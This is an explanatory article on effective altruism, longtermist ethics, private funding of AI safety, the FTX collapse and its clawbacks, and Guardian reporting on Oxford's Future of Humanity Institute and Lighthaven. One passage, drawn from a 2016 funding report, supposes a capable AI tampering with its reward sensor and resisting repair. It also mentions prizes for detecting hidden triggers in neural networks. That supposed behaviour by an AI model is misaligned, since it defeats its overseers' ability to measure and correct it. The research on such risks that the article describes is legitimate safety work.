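# The Guardian's reporting on effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

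## Effective altruism, longtermism and how they came to fund AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. It formed in Oxford around 2009 as a campaign to improve giving to the world's poorest people. Some of its largest donors later became the main private funders of AI safety, which here means research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, mainly very capable ones. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, has published articles and columns on the movement, its ideas and its money since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

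### Origins in global poverty

Toby Ord was a graduate student living on about £9,000 a year when he decided to give away most of his lifetime earnings. He and William MacAskill, a fellow Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade others to give 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing a career that does good. The two organisations wanted a shared legal entity so they could hire staff, and that December a small group of members voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name the founders did not expect the public ever to hear.

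The early movement compared charities by what each dollar achieved, often using figures from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. The classic recommendation was the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets in sub-Saharan Africa. According to *Inside effective altruism*, a critical survey of the movement that MIT Technology Review published in October 2022, GiveWell calculated that the $187 million it steered to malaria nets and medication in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, or about $5,200 a life. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 argument about the duties of the rich toward the poor inspired the movement's founders, puts the total so far at $1.4 billion directed to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives (*The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, 2026). These are estimates,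 and some rest on contested research. MIT Technology Review pointed to a 2004 study of deworming that other researchers could not replicate, though GiveWell still sent deworming charities more than $12 million in 2022.

Effective altruists applied the same calculation to careers. "Earning to give" means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, on the reasoning that a banker who pays for ten aid workers may do more good than one who becomes an aid worker. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was its most famous practitioner. Critics disliked the idea well before his downfall. Farhad Ebrahimi, who runs a foundation that gives money to communities to spend as they choose, told MIT Technology Review that people make enormous fortunes only at someone else's expense, and that donors who then decide where the money goes are acting like benevolent dictators. MacAskill had answered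 this kind of criticism in 2018, saying that before recommending work against inequality, he would need an argument that some particular way of opposing it was the best thing to do.

Alice Crary, in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), puts AI before poverty in the movement's origins. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, ran blogs on better reasoning in the 2000s. The rationalist community, a network that was concerned early with AI risk and overlaps with effective altruism, grew from one of them, LessWrong. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote. An earlier use, on a 2003 wiki about the technological "singularity", recommended work on the singularity as the most effective altruism available. Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's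 blogs by 2009 and had worked since 2006 with Nick Bostrom, founder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. The overlap was real and early, but it doesn't show that the work against poverty was a front or an afterthought. Giving What We Can recruited its members to fight poverty, and they gave accordingly.

### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford collection, includes a similarly worded definition by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). Journalists often use the word more narrowly. MIT Technology Review used it to mean the belief that unlikely but existential threats, such as an AI revolt or biological warfare, are humanity's most pressing problems. Many longtermists reach that conclusion, but it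 requires further premises about which threats are serious.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defends the stronger thesis that in many situations the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do. The paper argues that the expected future population is enormous, even on conservative estimates. It adds the moral premise that all the consequences of an action matter and that their importance does not depend on when they happen, so a death in the year 3000 is as bad as a death tomorrow. If spending today can slightly raise the chance that all those future people get to live, its expected benefit is a small probability multiplied by an enormous number of lives, which can exceed anything the same money would do for people alive now.

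Existential risk, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, for instance under a never-ending world tyranny. Extinction is the clearest case because it removes the whole future at once.

An example with invented round numbers shows how the sum works. A donor has $10 million. Mosquito nets at $5,000 a life would save 2,000 people. The alternative is research that would lower the chance of human extinction this century by one in ten million. The expected value of a gamble is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, all added together. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the research saves

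8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 lives in expectation,

and the nets are the better buy. Now suppose that a trillion more people will live if humanity survives. The research gains

1,000,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100,000 lives,

about fifty times what the nets achieve. The research is no more likely to work than before. The whole difference comes from counting future people, and from treating a life that never begins as a loss on the same scale as a death.

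Many people reject that last assumption. Crary objects that longtermists measure outcomes by total wellbeing, which implies that a vast population whose lives are barely tolerable counts as better than a smaller one whose lives are good. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion.

The main objection, though, is that nobody can measure probabilities this small, so the size of the imagined future settles the choice. In the example, the nets are the better choice only if the research cuts the risk by less than one in 500 million. If the future population is a quadrillion instead of a trillion, that threshold falls to one in 500 billion. Decision theorists call the underlying principle "fanaticism". It holds that for any certain benefit, and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the certain benefit.

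A thought experiment shows how far this can go. Suppose you are sure of one more year of happy life. A stranger offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of ten happy years and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. Most people would accept. He then offers a hundred years at slightly lower odds, then a thousand, and each trade looks as good as the one before. After ten trades, you have a 99% chance of ten billion years. After 50,000, you will almost certainly die at once, with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of living for a span too long to write out.

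Defenders of strong longtermism count this among the most serious objections they face. One reply is that the alternatives are worse. Anyone who refuses the hopeless gamble must refuse some trade along the way, turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a loss of a tenth of one per cent in probability. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) adds that a theory that avoids fanaticism must either rank structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Such a theory must also let today's choices depend on remote events that they cannot affect, even those in ancient Egypt.

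Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks the fanatic's position is the untenable one. Given minimal further assumptions, fanaticism makes any chance of infinite value better than any certain finite good. Nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible, so a consistent fanatic should put all their effort into looking for tiny differences in how likely each action is to produce it. That would lead a donor away from preventing extinction as well as from buying nets. Each side has shown that the other's view has implications that are hard to accept, and the dispute remains open.

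It matters less in practice if the probabilities are not tiny, and the donors who turned to AI mostly believed that they were not.

### Why donors turned to AI

Besides accepting longtermism, a donor to AI safety has to believe that AI is among the most likely causes of catastrophe, that too few people are working on the problem and that money would help. Many longtermists gave climate change lower priority because they thought it would probably not wipe out humanity, however many people it harmed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines far more capable than people, with aims that conflict with ours, were the greatest existential risk.

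Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It made its case for funding AI safety in May 2016, when Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* assessed the cause on importance, neglectedness and tractability, the three tests that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause.

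On importance, he put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10% or more within twenty years. He worried about misuse by terrorists or authoritarians, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was likely, but he was reasoning in terms of expected value and thought the stakes more than made up for the lower probability. On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations devoted to reducing the risks. Most had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning.

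His biggest doubt had long been tractability, because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be wasted. Conversations about open technical problems changed his mind. One concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A game-playing program can raise its reward only by playing better, but a more capable system acting outside a game might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then resist anyone who tried to repair it. Researchers could start on such problems in 2016 without knowing when these systems would arrive.

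Karnofsky's argument therefore relied on a twenty-year window and a one-in-ten chance. Crary dates MacAskill's coining of the word "longtermism" to the following year. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the chief executive, who had spent most of his time at Open Philanthropy on global health, recalls that he first doubted whether AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed.

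### The funders and what they paid for

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and had put $260 million into it by October 2022, by MIT Technology Review's count. The funding has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026.

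The early grants went mostly to training programmes and young research centres. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around a hundred at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Recent grants are far larger, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Other grants have supported work on policy and governance.

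Smaller funders supported the same cause. Jaan Tallinn, one of the first engineers at Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was a leading donor to MIRI. In 2021 he also gave $650 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Crary puts Elon Musk's gifts to the same institute at $14 million. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's longtermist grant-making fund, also supported the cause for part of 2022.

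"Effective altruist money" is too simple a label for all of this. Musk has praised MacAskill's book on longtermism, but MacAskill has said he worries about people confusing his philosophy with Musk's. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, an essay sympathetic to the movement, Olvera (2026) writes that many people now enter AI safety because they care about AI, with no attachment to effective altruism, and that AI safety is becoming a separate movement. The poverty work has also continued. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026.

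Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has close ties to effective altruism and recently listed its shares. *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that up to $156 billion could flow from Anthropic into philanthropy.

### The Guardian and the Observer

The Guardian began in 1821 as the *Manchester Guardian*. The Scott Trust owns all of its publisher, Guardian Media Group, and exists to protect the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. Open Philanthropy has made grants to the Guardian. The paper's journalists write its news reports, and its news editors oversee them. Its opinion pages also carry commissioned columns in which outside writers argue for their own views, so a columnist's attack on longtermism is not a finding by the newsroom.

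The Observer, founded in 1791, is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. It became the Guardian's sister paper in 1993, with its own editor. Guardian Media Group transferred it to Tortoise Media, a London news company, on 22 April 2025. *Tortoise plans for The Observer* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that the last edition under the old owner appeared on 20 April and the first under the new one on 27 April. The Observer got its first dedicated website that same week. Before then its journalism ran on the Guardian's site, so an article from 2024 that readers remember as the Guardian's may have been the Observer's.

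The following sections cover these articles second-hand, using independent pages that describe or respond to them. Those pages are too narrow a basis for judging the tone or balance of the coverage as a whole.

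## The FTX collapse and Bankman-Fried's money for AI safety

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Guardian published two articles about effective altruism and longtermism that month. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, had been one of the movement's largest donors for less than two years, but he had been connected with its leaders for ten.

### From a lunch at MIT to a prison sentence

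In 2012 MacAskill had lunch with Sam Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and suggested that he earn to give. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street after graduating in 2014. By his own account he gave away about half his salary, to animal-welfare groups and to organisations building the effective altruism movement. He then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Hoffower (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist*, reports that he started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017. He recruited effective altruist friends by promising that they could earn a lot and give most of it away. They instead put the profits into building an exchange, FTX, which opened in 2019. Bankman-Fried's net worth peaked at $26.5 billion. In 2021 MacAskill contacted him to ask whether he still planned to donate.

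When FTX failed, its customers were short about $8 billion, its investors $1.7 billion and its lenders $1.3 billion. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking customers' money to cover losses at Alameda. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026 (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). The judges wrote that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their funds were safe. He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

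Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024) reported that most creditors would receive more than their assets had been worth in dollars on the day of the bankruptcy, because cryptocurrency prices had since risen. Many had already sold their claims to investors in distressed assets. Kaplan gave Bankman-Fried no credit for the recoveries. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reported that the appeals court also found it irrelevant whether he could have repaid customers in full.

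### What the Future Fund gave to AI safety

The FTX Future Fund launched in late February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried promoted it with a longtermist argument, tweeting that billions of people are alive today but trillions could live great lives if we leave them a better world (quoted in Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*). MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund.

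The FTX Future Fund (2022) published a detailed update at the end of June. By then it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI had the most grants of any area, 76, but they came to only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and building up effective altruism itself received $34 million. The AI projects that the update gave as examples were a mixed group, and included these:

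| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Theoretical research on alignment |
| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | Repeating a 2016 survey on when AI will outperform people |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for spotting neural networks with hidden triggers |
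| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Support for safety research |

More than twenty students also received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer study or research, mostly in AI safety. Some of the money for other areas went to organizations in the same network, including about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own longtermist grants, and $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure.

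The fund made 60 of its 76 AI grants through "regranting", which accounted for $11 million of the $20 million. It gave more than a hundred people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and let them choose projects. Staff checked each choice mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund liked the speed and thought it would otherwise have missed most of these projects. It did not publish a list of regrantors. When a reader of the update asked for one, others replied that applicants would flatter or manipulate anyone named on it. One of them accepted that secrecy risked favouritism but thought this was the smaller danger.

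The Future Fund gave out its $20 million for AI in about four months, or about $5 million a month. Open Philanthropy had spent thirteen times as much on AI safety since 2015, but at an average of roughly $3 million a month. The Future Fund had therefore become a major source of new money for the field, though never its main supporter. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's total for all causes had reached $160 million by 1 September, so its final figure for AI was probably higher than $20 million.

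Not all of this money arrived. The fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quoted their open letter, which said there were "many committed grants" that the fund would be unable to honour. MacAskill signed it with Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Ketan Ramakrishnan. People who had already received money soon learned that they might have to give it back.

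### How the clawbacks worked

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's legal claim to recover money that the failed company paid out before it collapsed. The estate is whatever the company still owns, including its legal claims, and its managers try to recover as much as they can for the people the company owes.

Suppose a firm owes its customers $100 million and has $60 million left. If it gives $10 million to a charity and then fails, the customers get back 50 cents on the dollar instead of 60. American law lets the failed firm's estate undo a payment if the firm meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A donor gets no such value for a gift, so a charity may have to repay money that it accepted in good faith. Older gifts are harder to recover because time limits apply and the estate may struggle to prove that the firm was already insolvent.

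Effective Ventures was the largest case within the movement. Its British and American charities together housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects. The American charity had received about $25.2 million, $22.5 million of it in 2022 and most of the rest in 2018. It agreed to repay all of the 2022 money, and the estate dropped its claim to the earlier gifts. A commenter on a forum post by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought the charity had no workable defence for the 2022 money. The 2018 money was different because FTX went bankrupt more than four years later, and Alameda may not have been insolvent when it paid.

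The British charity returned another $4.2 million, according to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had repaid a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It promised that new donations would not pay for the settlements. Any money that had not come from FTX had been set aside with its original donor's support. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy.

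Effective Ventures had also passed some FTX money on to others. According to the court papers on the American settlement, suing many of these smaller recipients would have cost too much to be worthwhile, and some might have had further defences. The cost of suing probably also protected many people who received grants directly from the Future Fund, since 119 of its 262 grants were for less than $50,000.

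A larger organisation could still face a claim for money it had received indirectly. GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and passed it to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which protected the charities that had received the grants.

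The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on existential risk, returned its FTX funds after settlement proceedings and published the outcome for other recipients who might face claims. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, decided to return its $1.25 million grant before it knew what the law would require. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if not legally. ARC could afford to return the grant because it had spent little of it and had other supporters, and it acknowledged that the moral question was harder for groups without either advantage. It has since returned the money, minus expenses.

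Clawbacks also extended well beyond effective altruism. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported that Stanford University had agreed to return millions of dollars in gifts. Repaying FTX money therefore does not show that a recipient knew about the fraud.

### The Guardian's articles and the dispute over blame

The Guardian's two articles that November were "Power-hungry robots, space colonization, cyborgs: inside the bizarre world of 'longtermism'" and "Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?" Editors usually write headlines, so these are weak evidence of what either article argued. Other newspapers and magazines were asking similar questions. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* collected criticism from several of them, but not the Guardian. Michael Hiltzik of the *Los Angeles Times* wrote that FTX and effective altruism had "a sort of symbiotic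 relationship".

Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the movement. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient rationalisation for it, and that "either is bad".

The case that it encouraged him starts from expected value. Most people would not stake everything they own on a slightly favourable bet, because a second fortune would improve their lives much less than losing the first would harm them. A donor who wants to help the whole world may see no such difference, since there are always more people to help. Suppose he has $1 billion and can repeatedly bet all his money on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it. Each bet raises the expected total by 2%, so a donor who looks only at expected value will always accept. After ten bets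 the expected total is about $1.22 billion, but his chance of having any money left is about one in 840.

Reasoning like this could make a sincere altruist reckless. To become a fraudster, he must also decide that he may gamble with other people's money and lie to them about it. MacAskill rejected that step at once, writing that earning to give "in no way justifies fraud". Anyone who weighs the expected results honestly should reject it too, because they include the customers' losses and the damage to every cause that relied on the donor's name. But someone who feels sure he will win, or that nobody will find out, can leave those harms out. Effective altruism did not call for Bankman-Fried's theft, but a person who judges actions only by their expected results has less to restrain him when his estimates are wrong.

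It is much harder to establish whether he actually reasoned this way. The appeals court found that he spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments. The property is hard to explain as altruism, but the donations and investments could fit either an altruistic plan or ordinary ambition.

A commenter responding to MacAskill's later reflections on FTX argued that a group made up mostly of effective altruists had committed the fraud, motivated to some degree by "EA-style" reasoning. The commenter added that effective altruists are about one in a million of the world's people but had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds ever. That statistic is weak because it depends on a single fraud that was already known when the commenter chose what to count. The point about who was involved is stronger, because Bankman-Fried recruited his early colleagues through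 the movement and its good reputation helped his. MacAskill admitted as much in November 2022, when, according to Hoffower, he wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

The movement can also be criticised for depending on one donor, whatever Bankman-Fried's motives were. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, counts about $36 million that the Future Fund committed to organisations and programmes linked to MacAskill, who was advising the fund. It endorses the complaint that longtermists enriched their movement by indulging rich donors and ignoring where the money came from. It traces this to the philosophy itself, which it says takes existing political and economic institutions for granted. The grants are on record and gave the movement's leaders a reason not to look hard at their donor, but they do not show that anyone saw the fraud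 and kept quiet.

There had been warnings about Bankman-Fried's character. Another commenter on MacAskill's post cited a *Time* article in which former Alameda colleagues accused him of lying to investors and treating all the firm's money as one pool. The commenter took the article as evidence that the movement's leaders may have had good reason to suspect fraud against Alameda's investors. Someone else replied that a firm trading its own money would normally keep it in one pool, which answers the complaint about the accounts but not the allegation of lying.

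Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the criminal fraud. This is the best available evidence against the most serious accusation, but Effective Ventures commissioned the investigation and has not published the report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. The published finding also does not establish whether leaders ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty, and Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern.

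The investigation also delayed MacAskill's account. He writes that he had a post ready by March 2023, but Mintz objected that it might influence other witnesses. He recorded podcast interviews about FTX in March 2024. One commenter warned that the movement would look guiltier the more it proclaimed its innocence without evidence that outsiders could trust.

Effective Ventures has since tightened its checks on donors and decided to turn its projects into independent organisations. Separate boards may make it easier for one project to refuse a donor whom another accepts, but they do not add to the number of donors. The same commenter observed that Effective Ventures still had only one major donor, Open Philanthropy.

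## The 2024 articles on the Future of Humanity Institute and Lighthaven

Two articles on the Guardian's website in 2024 linked institutions that work on AI risk to eugenics, the idea of improving the human population by influencing which traits people pass on. Andrew Anthony, who writes for the Observer, published the first on 28 April under a headline that began "'Eugenics on steroids'". It was about Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed twelve days earlier. Seven weeks later, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston published "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties". The group was Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference campus in Berkeley. The article also covered FTX's attempt to recover about $5 million.

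### The institute's work and its funders

Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, initially for three years. Its first big project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding and dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve healthy people. The Oxford team worked on improving cognition. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that by about 2010 enhancement looked less important than global catastrophes and AI. He kept studying it, but the institute's main effort moved elsewhere.

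The institute turned to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011, with Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind among the speakers, and hired two technical AI safety researchers over the next two years. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance programme that became the institute's largest team. Other staff worked on pandemics, population ethics and the limits of what a future civilisation could achieve. The institute had also started Overcoming Bias, the group blog that LessWrong grew out of, so it shares some history with Lightcone.

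Effective altruist money came late to the institute. From 2005 to 2016, about 60% of its funding came from the Oxford Martin School, which the donor James Martin had endowed. The insurer Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times the roughly £4.4 million that Sandberg lists from the earlier funders. The institute already had its founder, its subject and a bestselling book by then, and the two grants paid for a large expansion.

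### The closure and Bostrom's email

The institute had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg blames the faculty's slow procedures for what he calls a "gradual suffocation". One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was how much it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

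The institute's closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds", a phrase Ough quotes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The Decoder highlighted a more self-critical passage from the final report, in which the institute conceded that it might have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. These accounts all come from the institute's side of the dispute. They explain why the staff found the faculty exasperating, but not why the faculty froze a group that still had millions of pounds to spend.

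By then Bostrom was also controversial because of an email he had sent to an internet mailing list in 1996, when he was a student. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. In January 2023 he published an apology in which he repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive. Critics faulted him for not rejecting the idea that genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, a question he said was outside his expertise. The Centre for Effective Altruism "unequivocally" condemned his words. Bostrom later wrote on his website that an Oxford investigation had ended in August 2023, and that the university had told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

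The freeze began more than two years before the apology, so the email cannot have caused it. The email could have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts at the end of 2023, but the investigation had already ended in Bostrom's favour, and the conflict over administration is enough to explain the closure.

The charge of eugenics is based on more than the email. The institute began with work on human enhancement, and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity could become less intelligent because less able people have more children. He thought other technologies would overtake this process long before it mattered. In his apology he denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the term, which usually means governments deciding who may have children. Someone who objects to any attempt to select for intelligence, voluntary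 or not, can fairly object to part of the institute's work. But "eugenics on steroids" poorly describes how the institute used most of its money, which arrived after AI and other catastrophic risks had become its main subjects.

### FTX's money and the purchase of Lighthaven

Wilson and Winston drew on a lawsuit to make a claim about Lightcone's money, and made another claim about the people who spoke at its venue. Keely (2023), in *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11*, had reported that the FTX estate was seeking records from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, a charity that provides a legal home for someone else's project. The estate sued to recover money on 13 May 2024. The docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the defendants as CFAR, Lightcone, FTX's own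 foundation and the company that owned the Lighthaven property. The estate's main ground for recovery was "fraudulent transfer", a term that describes the failed company's payment, not the recipient's conduct.

Lighthaven was then a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. Lightcone completed the purchase around 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The estate alleged that FTX's foundation had arranged two payments of $500,000 that July and August from an account belonging to North Dimension, a subsidiary of Alameda. The money went to a title company, which held it in escrow as a deposit on the hotel. The foundation had intended it as a loan, and the estate could find no record of repayment.

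The estate also alleged that a material part of a $1.5 million grant, approved on 3 October for Lightcone's general support, had helped to buy and renovate the hotel. It made this second allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet prove.

Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, whose company Slimrock Investments lent $20 million against the property. The loan was enough to cover the $16.5 million price and leave $3.5 million for renovation.

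Habryka replied that Lightcone had received about $4 million in FTX grants and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. The other $1 million was the deposit, which he said Lightcone had never owned. The title company was due to return it when the sale closed, but FTX failed within days and his contacts there were gone. He believed the title company still had the money. An escrow document he later showed the Guardian recorded the deposit as refunded to North Dimension. Perhaps the title company issued a refund that nobody collected, but either way Lightcone did not keep the money.

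The claim that FTX paid for Lighthaven is therefore wrong about the purchase, but some of what Wilson and Winston reported is accurate. Money from an FTX affiliate secured the deal for several months, and the estate was demanding about $5 million, roughly the grants plus the deposit. A grant for general support can also free an organisation's other funds for a building project. Habryka writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal from late 2024, that FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven, but he acknowledges that it encouraged Lightcone "to expand aggressively".

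### How the lawsuit ended

Before the estate sued, Lightcone offered it about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone had left. The estate refused without making a counter-offer. Habryka says he also tried to raise money for the creditors in 2023. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

The estate complained that its messages in 2023 had gone unanswered. Habryka admitted ignoring some of them. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and nearly all the lawyers he interviewed told him to wait, because anything he said could be used against him and it was unclear whether the estate could settle yet. He later thought this advice was "kind of a mistake". He also thought the law treated charities too harshly. A commenter answered that a charity that has spent a tainted donation at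 least got some use out of it, while the victims got none.

The two sides settled in 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure says the estate received $1.7 million, more than twice what it had turned down. Lightcone describes this as around half of its FTX funding, though it is closer to two-fifths of the $4 million Habryka mentioned earlier. Legal fees came to another 15%. The settlement did not decide whether any grant money had gone into the hotel.

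Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn will pay Lightcone only half of what the fund's advisers recommend until he has withheld $1.29 million. He thus financed both the purchase of the campus and much of the repayment to FTX's creditors.

Lightcone Infrastructure had few other large donors to turn to. Good Ventures no longer accepts Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund it, and Lightcone attributes this to concern for Dustin Moskovitz's reputation. Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, Lightcone said it expected to shut down and start selling the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million.

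### The speakers at Manifest

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. About 600 people attended it at Lighthaven in June 2024. Wilson and Winston objected to several speakers. Richard Hanania had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Jonathan Anomaly had published a paper called "Defending Eugenics". Stephen Hsu had resigned as a vice-president of Michigan State University in 2020 after protesters accused him of promoting scientific racism.

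Defenders of the festival quickly found mistakes in the article, and an attendee listed them in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024). Wilson and Winston had called Manifund a prediction market, but it is a grant programme. They had said that Lightcone, rather than CFAR, was the sole member of the company that owned Lighthaven, and had wrongly named Habryka as the company's registered agent. They had also reported that Habryka did not answer a request for comment, which he said he never received.

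The Guardian corrected the first three errors in a note dated 17 June, the day after publication, and added Habryka's comment about the escrow money. A reader copied the note into Gerard's forum thread, *WE DEMAND A CORRECTION TO uh various minor nitpicks*, where most posters were delighted with the article and pointed out that the corrections had not changed its account of the speakers. Critics of the article were unhappy with the amended version, and one counted ten paragraphs before it reached Habryka's denial and about fifty before it mentioned his evidence.

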